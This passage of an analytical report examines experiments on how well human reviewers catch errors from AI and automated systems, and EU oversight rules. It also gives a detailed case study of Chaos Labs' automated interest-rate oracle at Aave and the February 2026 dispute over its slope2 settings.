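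Supervisors can also lose the skill they need. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automating routine work leaves people with the hardest part, watching for the unexpected, and erodes their ability to do it. For example, a risk manager who hasn't set a borrowing rate for two years may have to choose one during a crash.

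Practice helps with the inattention, at least. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have established that operators monitor better if they take back control from time to time. On a lending platform, staff could set rates by hand on some quiet days, or write down their own rate before seeing the policy's.

### Which errors reviewers catch

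The largest of the recent experiments, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), had 2,784 participants, all paid online workers in the United States. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each with an emissions figure that an AI had supposedly read from the table, and had to mark the figure as right or wrong. The researchers wrote the figures themselves, without using a learned system, so that they could control which ones were false. Four of the seven figures that counted towards the score were wrong.

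Workers caught 82% of the errors when the digits were wrong, and about 77% when the figure belonged to another year or category. They caught only 31% when the figure broke a rule for valid values, although the rules were printed at the bottom of every screen. They also rejected good output: 79% marked a correct figure as wrong when only someone who knew two ways of accounting for purchased energy could tell it was right. Overall, they judged 66 to 68% of the figures correctly, so their error rate was about one third, the point at which the veto in the earlier example stops helping.

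For governance parameters, the difference between error types matters more than the average. A liquidation threshold of 8% instead of 80% resembles the errors that people caught, but a simple bound would catch it too. A threshold of 76% that looks normal but is wrong for the current borrowers resembles the errors they missed. Human review is most useful for errors that code cannot catch, and these workers were worst at catching that kind. Experts would probably have done better. The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it doesn't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused.

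Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to reject a figure. Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they marked one as wrong. These workers made fewer corrections and let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Beck and colleagues suggest having one person reject wrong figures and another correct them. On a lending platform, a reviewer could then block a change with one click and leave the old setting in force, while a colleague works out the right value.

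Workers who viewed AI favourably also let more errors through than sceptical workers did. The team behind a policy may therefore be the wrong people to supervise it.

### Professionals and a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues report an experiment that the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned money according to how well their chosen applicants had done.

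About a third of the professionals decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two learned models. The "generic" model used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The "fair" model received neither. The researchers told participants which model they had, showed them how each characteristic affected the grades, and warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

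The warning made no visible difference, since the professionals followed the biased model as readily as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the overall grades differed by two steps, they picked the applicant with the better grade only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the model, but they earned no more than the people who had no model.

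Yet the models still changed the outcomes. Professionals who decided alone favoured women. With the fair model that preference disappeared, while the generic model led to discrimination against women and against Italians. Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as *algorithm aversion*, an undue reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The overseers rejected much useful advice, but the bias still affected their choices.

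A 2025 trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave clearer evidence of automation bias. The 44 participants, all doctors in Pakistan, had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Diagnostic reasoning scores averaged 84.9% in the group given suggestions without errors and 73.3% in the group given suggestions with serious errors inserted by the researchers. About 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, as NEJM Clinician reports, so some may never have seen the false advice. The score measures the quality of their reasoning and does not show how often they rejected good suggestions.

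These results seem to conflict, and other studies are divided too. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Five of the nine had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Studies of experts doing their own kind of work found much weaker evidence of the bias, or none. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to check. Beck and colleagues offered half of their workers a chance of a bonus, which had no effect, but it was only 75 pence and went only to the most accurate tenth. Expertise probably reduces automation bias, though the trial with doctors shows that it does not remove it.

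### When errors are rare

Beck's workers saw so many errors that they had good reason to stay alert, but a working policy might make only one harmful change in several hundred. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) examined how rarity alone affects people's judgement, with no AI adviser involved. They reanalysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or non-cancerous. When one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells on average. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

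The students knew the proportion before each block of images, so it didn't surprise them. Epping and colleagues attribute the misses to a systematic bias toward answering "no" when people expect that answer. A reviewer who expects nearly every change of setting to be harmless would have the same tendency, perhaps a stronger one, since bad cases in the experiment were never rarer than one in ten.

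### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022), published before most of these experiments, examined 41 such policies and found two flaws. First, people cannot perform the oversight that the policies demand. Second, the policies therefore help to legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can point to the human in charge, and both the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility for harm the algorithms cause.

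The experiments only partly support the claim about people's abilities. Beck's workers caught about four in five wrong digits, so oversight can work against errors the overseer can recognise. The claim about legitimacy concerns how agencies and vendors behave, which none of these experiments tests. That claim could be true even if human review is useful. If reviewers catch two thirds of the errors and the public believes they catch nearly all, an agency can still adopt a system it should have rejected.

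Green would make institutions, rather than individual overseers, the main safeguard. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get approval through a democratic public review. A platform could adopt the evidence requirement without waiting for a law. It would mix harmful changes into a trial run, count how many its reviewers stop, and let the algorithm control the setting only if they stop enough of them.

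Others would rather improve the supervisor's job, and some of their proposals have been through experiments.

Giving supervisors better information has the most direct support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 doctors six cases, with wrong advice from ChatGPT in three of them. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light showing how three other language models rated its advice. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The contrast with the Joint Research Centre's general warning suggests that supervisors need to know which piece of advice to doubt. A lending platform could similarly show where independently built models disagree about a proposed rate, although this would not reveal errors that all the models share.

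Giving overseers more time is a common suggestion. Green told the Financial Times that they have tight schedules and many cases to review, according to the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025). In one of Beck and colleagues' analyses, workers who took longer caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. But the workers set their own pace, so the result does not show what extra time would do for a hurried reviewer.

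Parasuraman and Manzey's finding that complacency sets in when tasks compete for attention is a reason to limit workload, but none of the recent experiments varied the workload to find a safe level. The amount of review needed also depends on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two AI systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the cases from one system and 29.6% from the other. An institution choosing between two policies should therefore compare how much review they require as well as their average performance.

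A supervisor has authority if she can override the system without hurting her career. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that overriding can hurt her career if she has a target for the number of cases she handles. The recent experiments didn't vary authority. In the Joint Research Centre's study, all the professionals had the final say and used it freely, but this didn't make their decisions more profitable. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness. Permission to override is therefore not enough if people lack a good reason to use it or don't want to.

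*Planted test errors* are cases with a known answer, mixed in with the real ones. Epping and colleagues tested them in a field experiment on DiagnosUs, a platform where people label medical images. In every group, 20% of the real images showed cancerous cells. Among the planted images, on which workers received feedback, the share was either 20% or 50%. Workers in the 50% condition missed fewer cancerous cells in the real images, but they also raised more false alarms.

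Planted errors may work because of the feedback that reviewers get on them. When Beck and colleagues made the first three figures either all wrong or all right, workers did no better or worse on the remaining seven. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) that early experience with a system strongly shapes later behaviour. A platform that plants harmful changes should therefore tell reviewers immediately which ones they missed, and ensure that no planted change can reach the live market.

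Independent second reviewers help only under some conditions. Epping and colleagues combined the students' recorded judgements into majority votes of up to seven. This usually reduced errors, but when cancerous cells made up a tenth of the images, larger groups missed more of them. This happens because majority voting increases misses when each reviewer misses more than half of the bad cases. If three people each independently miss 30%, a majority misses about 22%, but if each misses 60%, a majority misses about 65%. If any one reviewer can block a change, three independent reviewers who each miss 60% let through only about 22% of the bad changes. However, this rule also blocks more good changes, and more bad ones get through if the reviewers all make the same mistakes.

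### Approving changes and watching their effects

A supervisor faces different demands when approving each change before it takes effect than when watching the system afterwards and stepping in if something goes wrong.

| | Approval before a change | Monitoring after a change |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | a short judgement on every change | long watching with little to do |
| Speed | every change waits for a person | changes apply at once, and harm lasts until someone notices |
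| Information | forecasts of the effects | the effects themselves, some of them late |
| Main danger | following wrong advice | missing a failure without an alarm |

Beck's workers spent about 55 seconds on each figure. At that pace, reviewing a platform's 500 proposed changes a day would take more than seven and a half hours without breaks. Monitoring removes this bottleneck but relies on the kind of attention people find hardest to keep up.

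The recent experiments mostly cover approval, and only of single cases. Each image, applicant or emissions figure stood alone, so a mistake on one did not change the next. Changes to a live setting, however, add up. If a policy cuts a liquidation threshold by half a percentage point twenty times, each cut looks harmless, but together they lower it from 80% to 70%. A reviewer who sees only the latest proposal may approve all twenty, so she should also see the total change since a fixed date.

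A changing setting also has no known correct value to check reviewers' decisions against. Beck and colleagues knew the correct emissions figures, but a lender may never learn what would have happened at another rate. This makes reviewers harder to train and score. A mistake also does more harm, because a single setting can affect every borrower in a pool.

The experiment closest to supervising a stream of changing settings used a simulated chemical plant. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, had 47 people deal with faults in the production of formaldehyde. Some had a system that combined an expert-built model of the plant with a learned policy to recommend specific control values. It reduced their perceived workload and helped them keep track of the plant. This shows that useful advice helps operators, but the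 experiment did not test whether they would catch harmful advice, because the faults were in the plant and not in the recommendations.

The percentages from these experiments do not carry over to the supervision of live settings, but the mechanisms behind them probably do. Reviewers of settings will also spot a wrong digit more easily than a wrong judgement, and will tend to miss problems they rarely see. A better test would have risk managers supervise a simulated lending market for several weeks. The researchers would make one in every few hundred changes harmful, let some of the harm build up over many small steps, and record missed harmful changes, needless vetoes and the time to each intervention.

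### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, detect malfunctions and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system in a safe state. The article explicitly requires that they be able to remain aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

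These duties cover only some of the settings that a learned policy might adjust. The Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves a listed purpose or is a safety component of certain regulated products. The list includes judging the creditworthiness of individuals, selecting job applicants, deciding who is entitled to public benefits, and safety components in the supply of electricity or water. A learned policy that sets a cut-off score for individual bank loans would probably count as high-risk, but one that changes the borrowing rate for an entire lending pool, or the score at which a social network removes posts, probably would not. The Act does not cover feedback rules such as Ethereum's base fee, because its definition of AI excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people.

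Article 14 does not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Those duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The experiments suggest that meeting these requirements may not be enough. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study had most of what the article requires. They knew about the generic model's bias, saw how it arrived at its grades and could overrule it, but it still influenced their choices. The doctors in the 2025 trial had taken a course on AI and could ignore ChatGPT, but its errors still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so we don't know whether they would have done even worse without the course. Neither study tested an emergency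 stop.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the fuller report on the same study, describes Article 14 as a sound foundation that still has to be turned into concrete practices. It recommends guidelines on when to override, regular monitoring of outcomes, and a way for overseers to justify their overrides. Requiring a written explanation for every override could backfire, since Beck's workers corrected less when a correction meant extra work. A short note written after the overseer has stopped the change would carry less of this risk.

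Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so a provider could supply the explanations, the warning and the stop button without knowing whether anyone would use them in time. Requiring the evidence Green calls for would close this gap, and regulators could use the period before December 2027 to decide what form that evidence should take.

When a system is used to identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the article generally requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Since either can refuse, this avoids the fault of a majority vote. If each independently confirms 30% of false matches, both will confirm 9% of them. The real figure will be higher if the second person knows that the first has already agreed.

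### The kill function in algorithmic trading

Investment firms in the EU have had a more specific duty since 2018. Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires any firm that trades by algorithm to have a *kill function* that can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every market to which it is connected. The duty applies whether the algorithm is a fixed rule or a learned policy. A firm also remains responsible for trading software that it buys, even if the vendor's model is closed.

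Cancelling orders does not reverse completed trades, but a false alarm usually does little harm because the firm can place its orders again. The earlier rule for acting under uncertainty therefore implies that staff should press the button even when they think the problem is probably not real.

Supervisors still have to notice that something is wrong, and research on complacency gives little reason to expect that they will do so reliably without help. The regulation requires both the trader in charge of an algorithm and a separate risk function to monitor it in real time, using systems that raise an alert within five seconds of the relevant event. It also requires automatic checks that block orders exceeding set limits on price, value or volume before they reach the market. This arrangement fits the experimental findings better than Article 14 does, because much of the protection works even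 if nobody is paying attention. The experiments don't show how quickly a trader would respond to the alert.

The regulation requires a trading system to switch itself off after a strategy has run a set number of times, and it stays off if no designated member of staff is paying enough attention to turn it back on. A lending platform could similarly let a policy make, say, ten changes before a person has to renew its permission. That person might approve the renewal without looking, so the request should show the total effect of the ten changes and occasionally include a planted error. If she doesn't respond, the platform should return to the fallback setting.

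## A deployed system: automatic risk settings at the lender Aave

From late 2024, software changed some of Aave's settings in live markets without a person approving each change. Token holders had voted on the limits, and the firm Chaos Labs calculated the new values. Aave ended these updates after a faulty one caused wrongful liquidations in March 2026 (see the next section). A month earlier, two of Aave's advisers had argued publicly over whether the system was doing what voters had approved.

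### From votes to automatic updates

Aave originally required a vote on every settings change. Its first risk steward removed this requirement only for raising the caps on deposits and loans. Two firms, Chaos Labs and Gauntlet, advised on these increases. BGD Labs recalled that the two firms sometimes disagreed, and that the cap then either went to a vote or stayed the same. Aave lost this second opinion when Gauntlet later left.

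A vote that closed on 1 November 2024 gave the stewards much wider powers. The proposal, BGD Labs' *[ARFC]. Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS) activation*, set up two stewards that ran the same code. The first, which Chaos Labs operated by hand, covered eleven kinds of setting, including liquidation thresholds. The second was a pilot that took its values directly from a Chaos Labs risk oracle and could change only the interest rate curve for ether in a single market, now called Ethereum Prime. Token holders voted about 823,000 tokens in favour and 0.01 against.

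BGD Labs left out a timelock because it thought the limits were enough protection. Instead, it would co-sign the manual changes for the first month or two, checking them for mistakes but not judging the recommendations. The pilot program for automatic changes had no co-signer.

By May 2025, risk oracles were also adjusting caps on three other blockchains. In August 2025, token holders approved automatic changes to slope2, which sets how steeply the borrowing rate climbs above the kink. In November, they approved a common set of contracts for all the automatic updates. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs' *[ARFC] Chaos Risk Agents* describes these contracts.

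### The path of one update

On 16 February 2026, the oracle raised slope2 for ether from 6.73% to 9.15% on Ethereum Core, Aave's main market. Under the new contracts, such an update goes through these steps.

A program on Chaos Labs' computers simulates the market and works out when a setting should change. According to Chaos Labs' *Post-Mortem*, the new value must then pass a series of tests and comply with written rules. Chaos Labs' *Risk Oracles* explains that the program publishes the value to the risk oracle's contract on the blockchain, with the name of the setting and the time. Borrowers still pay the old rate at this point.

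An automatic service called a keeper then queries another contract, the Agent Hub, to check whether it can apply the update. According to Chaos Labs' *Chaos Agents*, the hub blocks the update if someone has triggered the circuit breaker, if the update has expired, if a keeper has already applied it, or if the minimum delay since the last change has not passed. For slope2 the minimum delay is 8 hours, and the previous change was 71 hours old.

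The hub passes the update to an *agent*, a small contract that handles one kind of setting. The agent compares the new value with the current one. The rise is 2.42 points and the limit is 4, so the agent writes 9.15% into Aave's configuration. Aave accepts the value because its token holders have given the agent a role called RISK_ADMIN. The new rate applies immediately.

These checks cover the update's age, timing and size, but not whether slope2 should rise or fall, so a cut of 2.42 points, to 4.31%, would also have passed. Aave relied entirely on Chaos Labs' calculation for the direction of a change.

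The system was better protected against an outage. In the earlier version, anyone could apply a published update if the keepers failed, and updates expired after six hours so that nobody could apply an old one, according to BGD Labs' *Aave Generalized Risk Stewards (AGRS)*. But neither feature helps if the oracle fails to publish a needed update.

### The settings, their limits and the power to stop them

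*AGRS (Risk Stewards) migration to Risk Agents* lists the automatic settings that moved to the new contracts:

| Setting | Where | Largest change | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caps on deposits and loans | seven blockchains | 30% of the current cap | 3 days |
| Maximum loan, liquidation threshold and liquidation bonus for Pendle tokens | Ethereum Core, Plasma | 0.5 points | 3 days |
| Discount rate used to price Pendle tokens | Ethereum Core, Plasma | 1 point | 2 days |
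| Kink, base rate, slope1 and slope2 for ether | Ethereum Prime | 3, 0.5, 0.5 and 5 points | 1 day |
| slope2 for ether and dollar tokens | Ethereum Core, Linea | 4 points | 8 hours |

The Pendle tokens are claims that pay out in full on a fixed date, so their price and risk change predictably as that date approaches. They are the only assets on the list with automatic liquidation thresholds. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs also list oracles that cap the prices of yield-bearing tokens, and one of these oracles caused the liquidations of March 2026.

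Every limit in the table restricts the size of each change, and the proposal sets no absolute minimum or maximum for any setting. Ten successive increases of 30%, which take 27 days, would multiply a cap by almost 14. Slope2 could move by 12 points a day in either direction as long as the oracle kept publishing changes.

Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Supply and Borrow Cap Risk Oracle Constraint Specification* (2025) excluded three groups from the automatic system: assets listed for less than 30 days, assets that served as collateral only in a special borrowing mode, and markets with caps below $5 million. The manual steward handled these and could double a cap in one step. This division is sensible because a new or small market gives a simulation little reliable data.

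Aave's token holders had full legal control of the automatic system, in the sense that the contract that carries out their votes owned the hub and administered every agent. By voting, they could disable an agent, tighten its limits or revoke its RISK_ADMIN role. But a vote takes days, and slope2 could change three times a day. In the earlier version, a guardian could also block a single update.

People had two faster ways to intervene. An emergency group could pause or freeze a market (*[ARFC] Risk Stewards Cooldown Reduction & Umbrella Pauser Role Reassignment*), and the manual steward could replace a rate set by the oracle. LlamaRisk's *Slope2 Parameter Adjustments for Risk Oracle Deployment* called the manual steward a reliable backstop. But the steward's wallet needed signatures from both BGD Labs and Chaos Labs, as LlamaRisk's *Ensuring Continuity of Aave's Risk Management* later recorded.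 Chaos Labs could therefore block any correction of its own oracle by this route, and BGD Labs had no mandate to propose one.

The minimum delay also slowed corrections. According to BGD Labs' documentation, it applies to both increases and decreases, so a steward that had just raised a setting by mistake had to wait before lowering it again. Experience with the manual steward later led to two opposing proposals. One would have cut the delay between changes from 72 to 36 hours for six settings, because the longer wait had slowed the response to incidents. The other, *[ARFC] Manual Risk Agents (manual AGRS migration)*, favoured adding a timelock so that people could see a change before it took effect.

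### How much of it was learned

The contracts on the blockchain are public, and outside firms audited them. But the program that calculated the values was not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was learned.

As designed, slope2 followed a feedback rule. Chaos Labs used simulations to choose the rule's two main coefficients. It discarded every pair that failed a test of depositors' safety, then picked the pair that gave the lowest and steadiest borrowing rates. Searching for two numbers in a hand-written formula is much closer to tuning a rule than to training a neural network.

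The clearest evidence of learning comes from a plan for another setting. Chaos Labs' *[ARFC] Interest Rate Curve Risk Oracle* proposed to adjust slope1, the slope of the interest rate curve below the kink, for dollar tokens. The program would learn how total borrowing responds to the rate by fitting up to twelve simple models to seven days of data and testing them on the next three. An ordinary optimisation would then use the best model to calculate the slope that brings in the most interest without pushing utilisation past a limit. Chaos Labs called this "a simple machine learning framework".

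One of the models assumes that borrowing changes by a fixed percentage for each 1% change in the rate. If that figure is −0.5 and the rate rises from 4% to 5%, borrowing falls by about 11% and interest revenue rises by about 12%. The program would therefore keep raising the rate on borrowers who can't borrow elsewhere. Chaos Labs justified using revenue as a measure of welfare on the grounds that every borrower on Aave is also a depositor. This argument is weak, because someone who deposits ether and borrows dollars gains nothing from higher interest on dollars.

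The plan also treated deposits as fixed at each moment, although Chaos Labs had argued for automating slope2 because large depositors leave suddenly. The November 2025 list of active oracles omits the dollar-token version but includes one that sets slope1 for ether on Ethereum Prime. Nothing public shows whether that oracle used the same method.

### The operator's own figures

All the figures for the system's performance come from Chaos Labs. In May 2025, it reported 140 cap updates across three blockchains holding over $3.5 billion in deposits. Chaos Labs' *February 2026* (2026) lists 179 updates for Pendle tokens, 34 for caps and 29 for slope2 that month. Protos' *Oracle error adds to turmoil at DeFi giant Aave* reports that, after the faulty update of March 2026, the firm's founder, Omer Goldberg, said its oracles had previously delivered over 1,200 payloads (packages of one or more changes)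 with "zero incidents".

Even a perfect record of that length is limited evidence of reliability. If every payload had the same independent chance of failing, 1,200 successes would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of one in 400. At that rate, February's volume of 242 updates would produce a failure about every seven weeks, if each update was a separate payload. The record also depends on what Chaos Labs counts as an incident, and it leaves out occasions when the oracle should have acted but didn't. LlamaRisk had complained about such inaction in February.

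### The formula for slope2

The formula was meant to replace an immediate jump in the borrowing rate with a gradual rise. If utilisation goes above the kink, slope2 starts low and grows for as long as the shortage lasts. When utilisation falls back below the kink, slope2 shrinks again:

above the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(g × x × t)

below the kink: new slope2 = old slope2 × exp(−λ × t)

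Here t is the elapsed time, and g and λ set the speed of growth and decay. The overshoot x is (U − K)/(1 − K), where U is utilisation and K is the kink. It runs from 0 at the kink to 1 when borrowers have taken out everything.

Chaos Labs did not publish the value of g, so this example uses an invented one, 0.05 per hour. If the kink is at 92% and utilisation stays at 98%, x is 0.75. A slope2 that starts at 8% then rises to 10.8% after 8 hours, 14.6% after 16 and 19.7% after 24. With ether's slope1 of 2.35%, the borrowing rate climbs from 8.35% to about 17.1% in a day. Under the old fixed slope2 of 20%, the rate would have been 17.35% from the start.

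The formula is for continuous growth, but the contracts allowed only one change every 8 hours. In this example, the third increase would be 5.1 points, so the 4-point limit would apply and slope2 would reach 18.6% instead of 19.7%.

*[ARFC] Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* also described a floor and a ceiling for the borrowing rate that would be "enforced mechanically, not heuristically". Before the launch, Chaos Labs cut ether's slope2 on Ethereum Core from 20% to 8%, which it described as the parameter's minimum value. LlamaRisk supported the plan but advised allowing 6 to 8 percentage points per change instead of 4, in case borrowers reacted differently under stress. It also advised starting with only a few markets.

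### Two shortages in February 2026

Early in February, a fall in the market forced a large borrower, Trend Research, to unwind a position that had over 600,000 ether as collateral. Other depositors withdrew ether too, and utilisation on Ethereum Core rose. LlamaRisk's *Retro* (2026) reconstructed what followed from blockchain records:

| Time (UTC) | Utilisation | slope2 | Borrowing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
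| 1–5 February | 85–88% | 8% | about 2.2% |
| 6 February, 07:00 | 92.53% | 8% | 2.88% |
| 6 February, 13:00 | 95.42% | 6.5% | 5.13% |
| 15 February, 02:00 | 99.85% | 6.73% | 9.01% |

Utilisation passed the kink, which was then set at 92%, on the morning of 6 February. Under the published formula, slope2 should have started to rise, but six hours later the oracle cut it to 6.5%. With slope2 at 8%, borrowers would have paid about 5.8% at that moment, so the cut saved them roughly 0.6 points. The oracle kept slope2 at 6.5% for 14 hours, then raised it to 8.36%, and eight hours later to 9.75%.

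On the afternoon of 7 February, Chaos Labs used the manual steward to raise the kink from 92% to 94% and slope1 from 2.35% to 2.45%. Utilisation was 93.82%, which the change put below the kink. The curve's formula implies that the borrowing rate dropped from about 4.6% to 2.4%. This manual change affected the rate more than the oracle's cut the day before.

Slope2 then stayed at 9.75% for 97 hours before the oracle lowered it in steps to 6.73%. LlamaRisk counted 125 consecutive hours below the published floor of 8%, but the start and end times it gives, 05:00 on 12 February and 10:00 on 16 February, are 101 hours apart.

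Utilisation rose above the new kink on the afternoon of 14 February. That night, one depositor withdrew about 69,400 ether, worth $138.6 million. At the peak, the borrowing rate was:

2.45 + 6.73 × (99.85 − 94)/6 = 9.0%

The highest possible rate on this curve was 9.18%, compared with 22.45% under the old fixed slope2 of 20%. At 99.85% utilisation, the rate under the old slope would have been 21.95%. The looper from the opening example would have lost about $14 a day at 9% and $46 a day at 21.95%. At that utilisation, only $1,500 of every $1 million in deposits was available for withdrawal.

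The oracle did not change slope2 until 43 hours after utilisation passed the kink. LlamaRisk's records end on the evening of 17 February, when utilisation was still above 94%.

### Chaos Labs' answer

Chaos Labs denied that the oracle had departed from its specification. It said that 8% was a starting value that its staff could adjust, and that no contract enforced it as a minimum.

Chaos Labs also said that the cut to 6.5% was deliberate. Many borrowers of ether on Aave are loopers who hold staking tokens, which represent ether locked up to help run the network in return for a yield. That yield was falling, and the queue to start staking had grown to more than 60 days. Chaos Labs thought a high borrowing rate would have forced loopers to sell staking tokens into a weak market, lowering the value of the collateral behind other loans. It had slowed the growth of slope2 during the second shortage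 for the same reason.

The oracle went for long periods without making a change because the approved limits forced it to move in steps, and it skipped changes that were too small to matter. Utilisation had also stayed too close to the kink for the formula to produce a larger change.

Finally, Chaos Labs said there had been no rush to repay, since borrowers had repaid only about 340,000 ether while more than 600,000 had left the pool since 2 February. It also said the shortage had caused no bad debt and staking tokens had stayed close to their normal prices.

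Some evidence from before LlamaRisk complained suggests that Chaos Labs wanted lower rates. Chaos Labs' *Adjust WETH Interest Rate Curve on Aave V3* (2026), published on 7 February to explain the change to the kink, described the oracle as capping the sharpest rate spikes and preventing runaway borrowing costs.

### What explains the low rate

Both sides partly blamed the limits on each change. LlamaRisk suspected that these limits might be the main obstacle to a fast response, and they would have slowed a return to the old curve. At 4 percentage points per change, going from 6.73% to 20% takes four updates (to 10.73%, 14.73%, 18.73% and 20%). With updates 8 hours apart, that takes at least 24 hours. At 8 points per change, the upper figure LlamaRisk had suggested, two updates 8 hours apart would have been enough.

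But the 4-point limit cannot explain what happened in February. Slope2 stayed between 6.5% and 9.75%, a range of 3.25 points, so the oracle never attempted a 4-point change. During the 43 hours without a response, it could have raised slope2 by 24 points in six changes. The 8-hour delay may have held back the second increase on 7 February, but it does not explain a cut.

The rises on 7 February do fit the published formula. Slope2 growth averaged 1.8% an hour up to the first increase and 1.9% an hour up to the second. The borrowing rates that LlamaRisk recorded for most of this time imply utilisation of about 95% to 97%. At almost full utilisation, the same g would give growth of between 2.7% and 5.3% an hour. If slope2 had grown at 5.3% an hour for all 11 hours from when utilisation crossed the kink on 14 February to the peak, it would have reached about 12%, and the borrowing rate would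 have been about 14%.

On this estimate, the oracle's inaction explains at most 5 points of the 13-point gap between the actual rate and the old curve's rate. The rest came from the design that token holders had approved, in which the rate starts low and climbs slowly. The inaction mattered more over the next two days, when utilisation stayed high and the formula would have kept raising the rate.

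The published texts support LlamaRisk's position on the floor. Voters who read that the bounds were mechanical and that 8% was the minimum had good reason to expect a floor of 8%. But the contracts limited only the size of each change, which supports Chaos Labs' position. LlamaRisk later did not treat 8% as essential. After it took over Chaos Labs' advisory role, its *Risk Stewards* (2026) recommended raising ether's slope2 on Ethereum Core from an emergency value of 3% back to 6%, its level before an unrelated incident in April.

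Token holders could have avoided this part of the dispute by putting the floor into the agent's contract. Chaos Labs and BGD Labs had designed the agents to accept custom numerical limits, and a contract with an 8% floor would have rejected the cut to 6.5%.

Chaos Labs' answer also doesn't make clear who made the decision. The company describes the changes as deliberate choices by the people responsible for the settings, but attributes the slower growth in the second shortage to a policy that its algorithm derived. Either staff changed the coefficients during the shortage, in which case people at the vendor were adjusting a system that voters knew as an automatic formula, or the algorithm made the change under a rule that voters had never seen. Either could have been the right response to the staking queue, but neither matches the published formula, which has no term for staking yields or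 queues.

Outsiders could not find out which it was, because they could see every value of slope2 on the blockchain but not g, λ, the floor and ceiling in use, or any manual intervention. This is the firmest conclusion from the dispute, and it holds whichever side was right about the rates. LlamaRisk asked for a full account of the episode and a public register of the coefficients. Chaos Labs promised timely notice of changes to the coefficients or the algorithm. The last reply in the discussion came from another participant, who said that this did not replace a post-mortem and asked for one of a page or two, with the exact values and a cause for each departure from the formula.

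### Would a faster rise have helped?

LlamaRisk thought the shortages seemed to last longer than they would have under the old curve. The best support for this comes from Chaos Labs itself. In the same week, a large withdrawal pushed utilisation for ether on the Plasma blockchain to between 99% and 100% for more than a day. The oracle was not running there, and slope2 was fixed at 8%. In *Adjustment of Slope 2 on Aave V3 Plasma* (2026), Chaos Labs called the resulting maximum rate of about 10.5% too low to bring in repayments or deposits. It raised slope2 there to 14%, while defending an even lower maximum rate of 9.18% on Ethereum Core.

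The two positions may be consistent. The Plasma pool held about 8,000 ether, so even a rush to repay there would have had little effect on the price of staking tokens. On Ethereum Core, borrowers repaid more than 40 times that amount in February alone.

LlamaRisk's earlier data give some reason to doubt that a much higher rate would have helped. It had found a wave of repayments at 4% but no statistically significant effect at 6.5%. The rate was above 4% during much of the first shortage and at the peak of the second, so the most sensitive borrowers may already have repaid. But those data provide little evidence about the effect of rates near 22%.

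The absence of bad debt doesn't settle the question either. Chaos Labs counted losses to the pool, but a depositor who cannot withdraw for two days is also harmed, even if she is eventually paid in full. A higher rate would have partly compensated her at the borrowers' expense.

Measuring the effect of a faster rise would require similar pools that faced a similar shortage under different curves. A staged launch like the one LlamaRisk had recommended could have provided them, if pools still waiting for the oracle had kept their old slopes. Instead, Chaos Labs' *Introducing the Aave Slope2 Risk Oracle* announced a standard slope2 of 8% for ether while the oracle was live only on Ethereum Core and Linea. In pools like Plasma's, this removed the comparison and left borrowers and depositors with a poor fallback setting, because 8% was meant as the starting point for an oracle that would raise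 it.

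## Case reports: wrong liquidations at Aave and Moonwell in 2026

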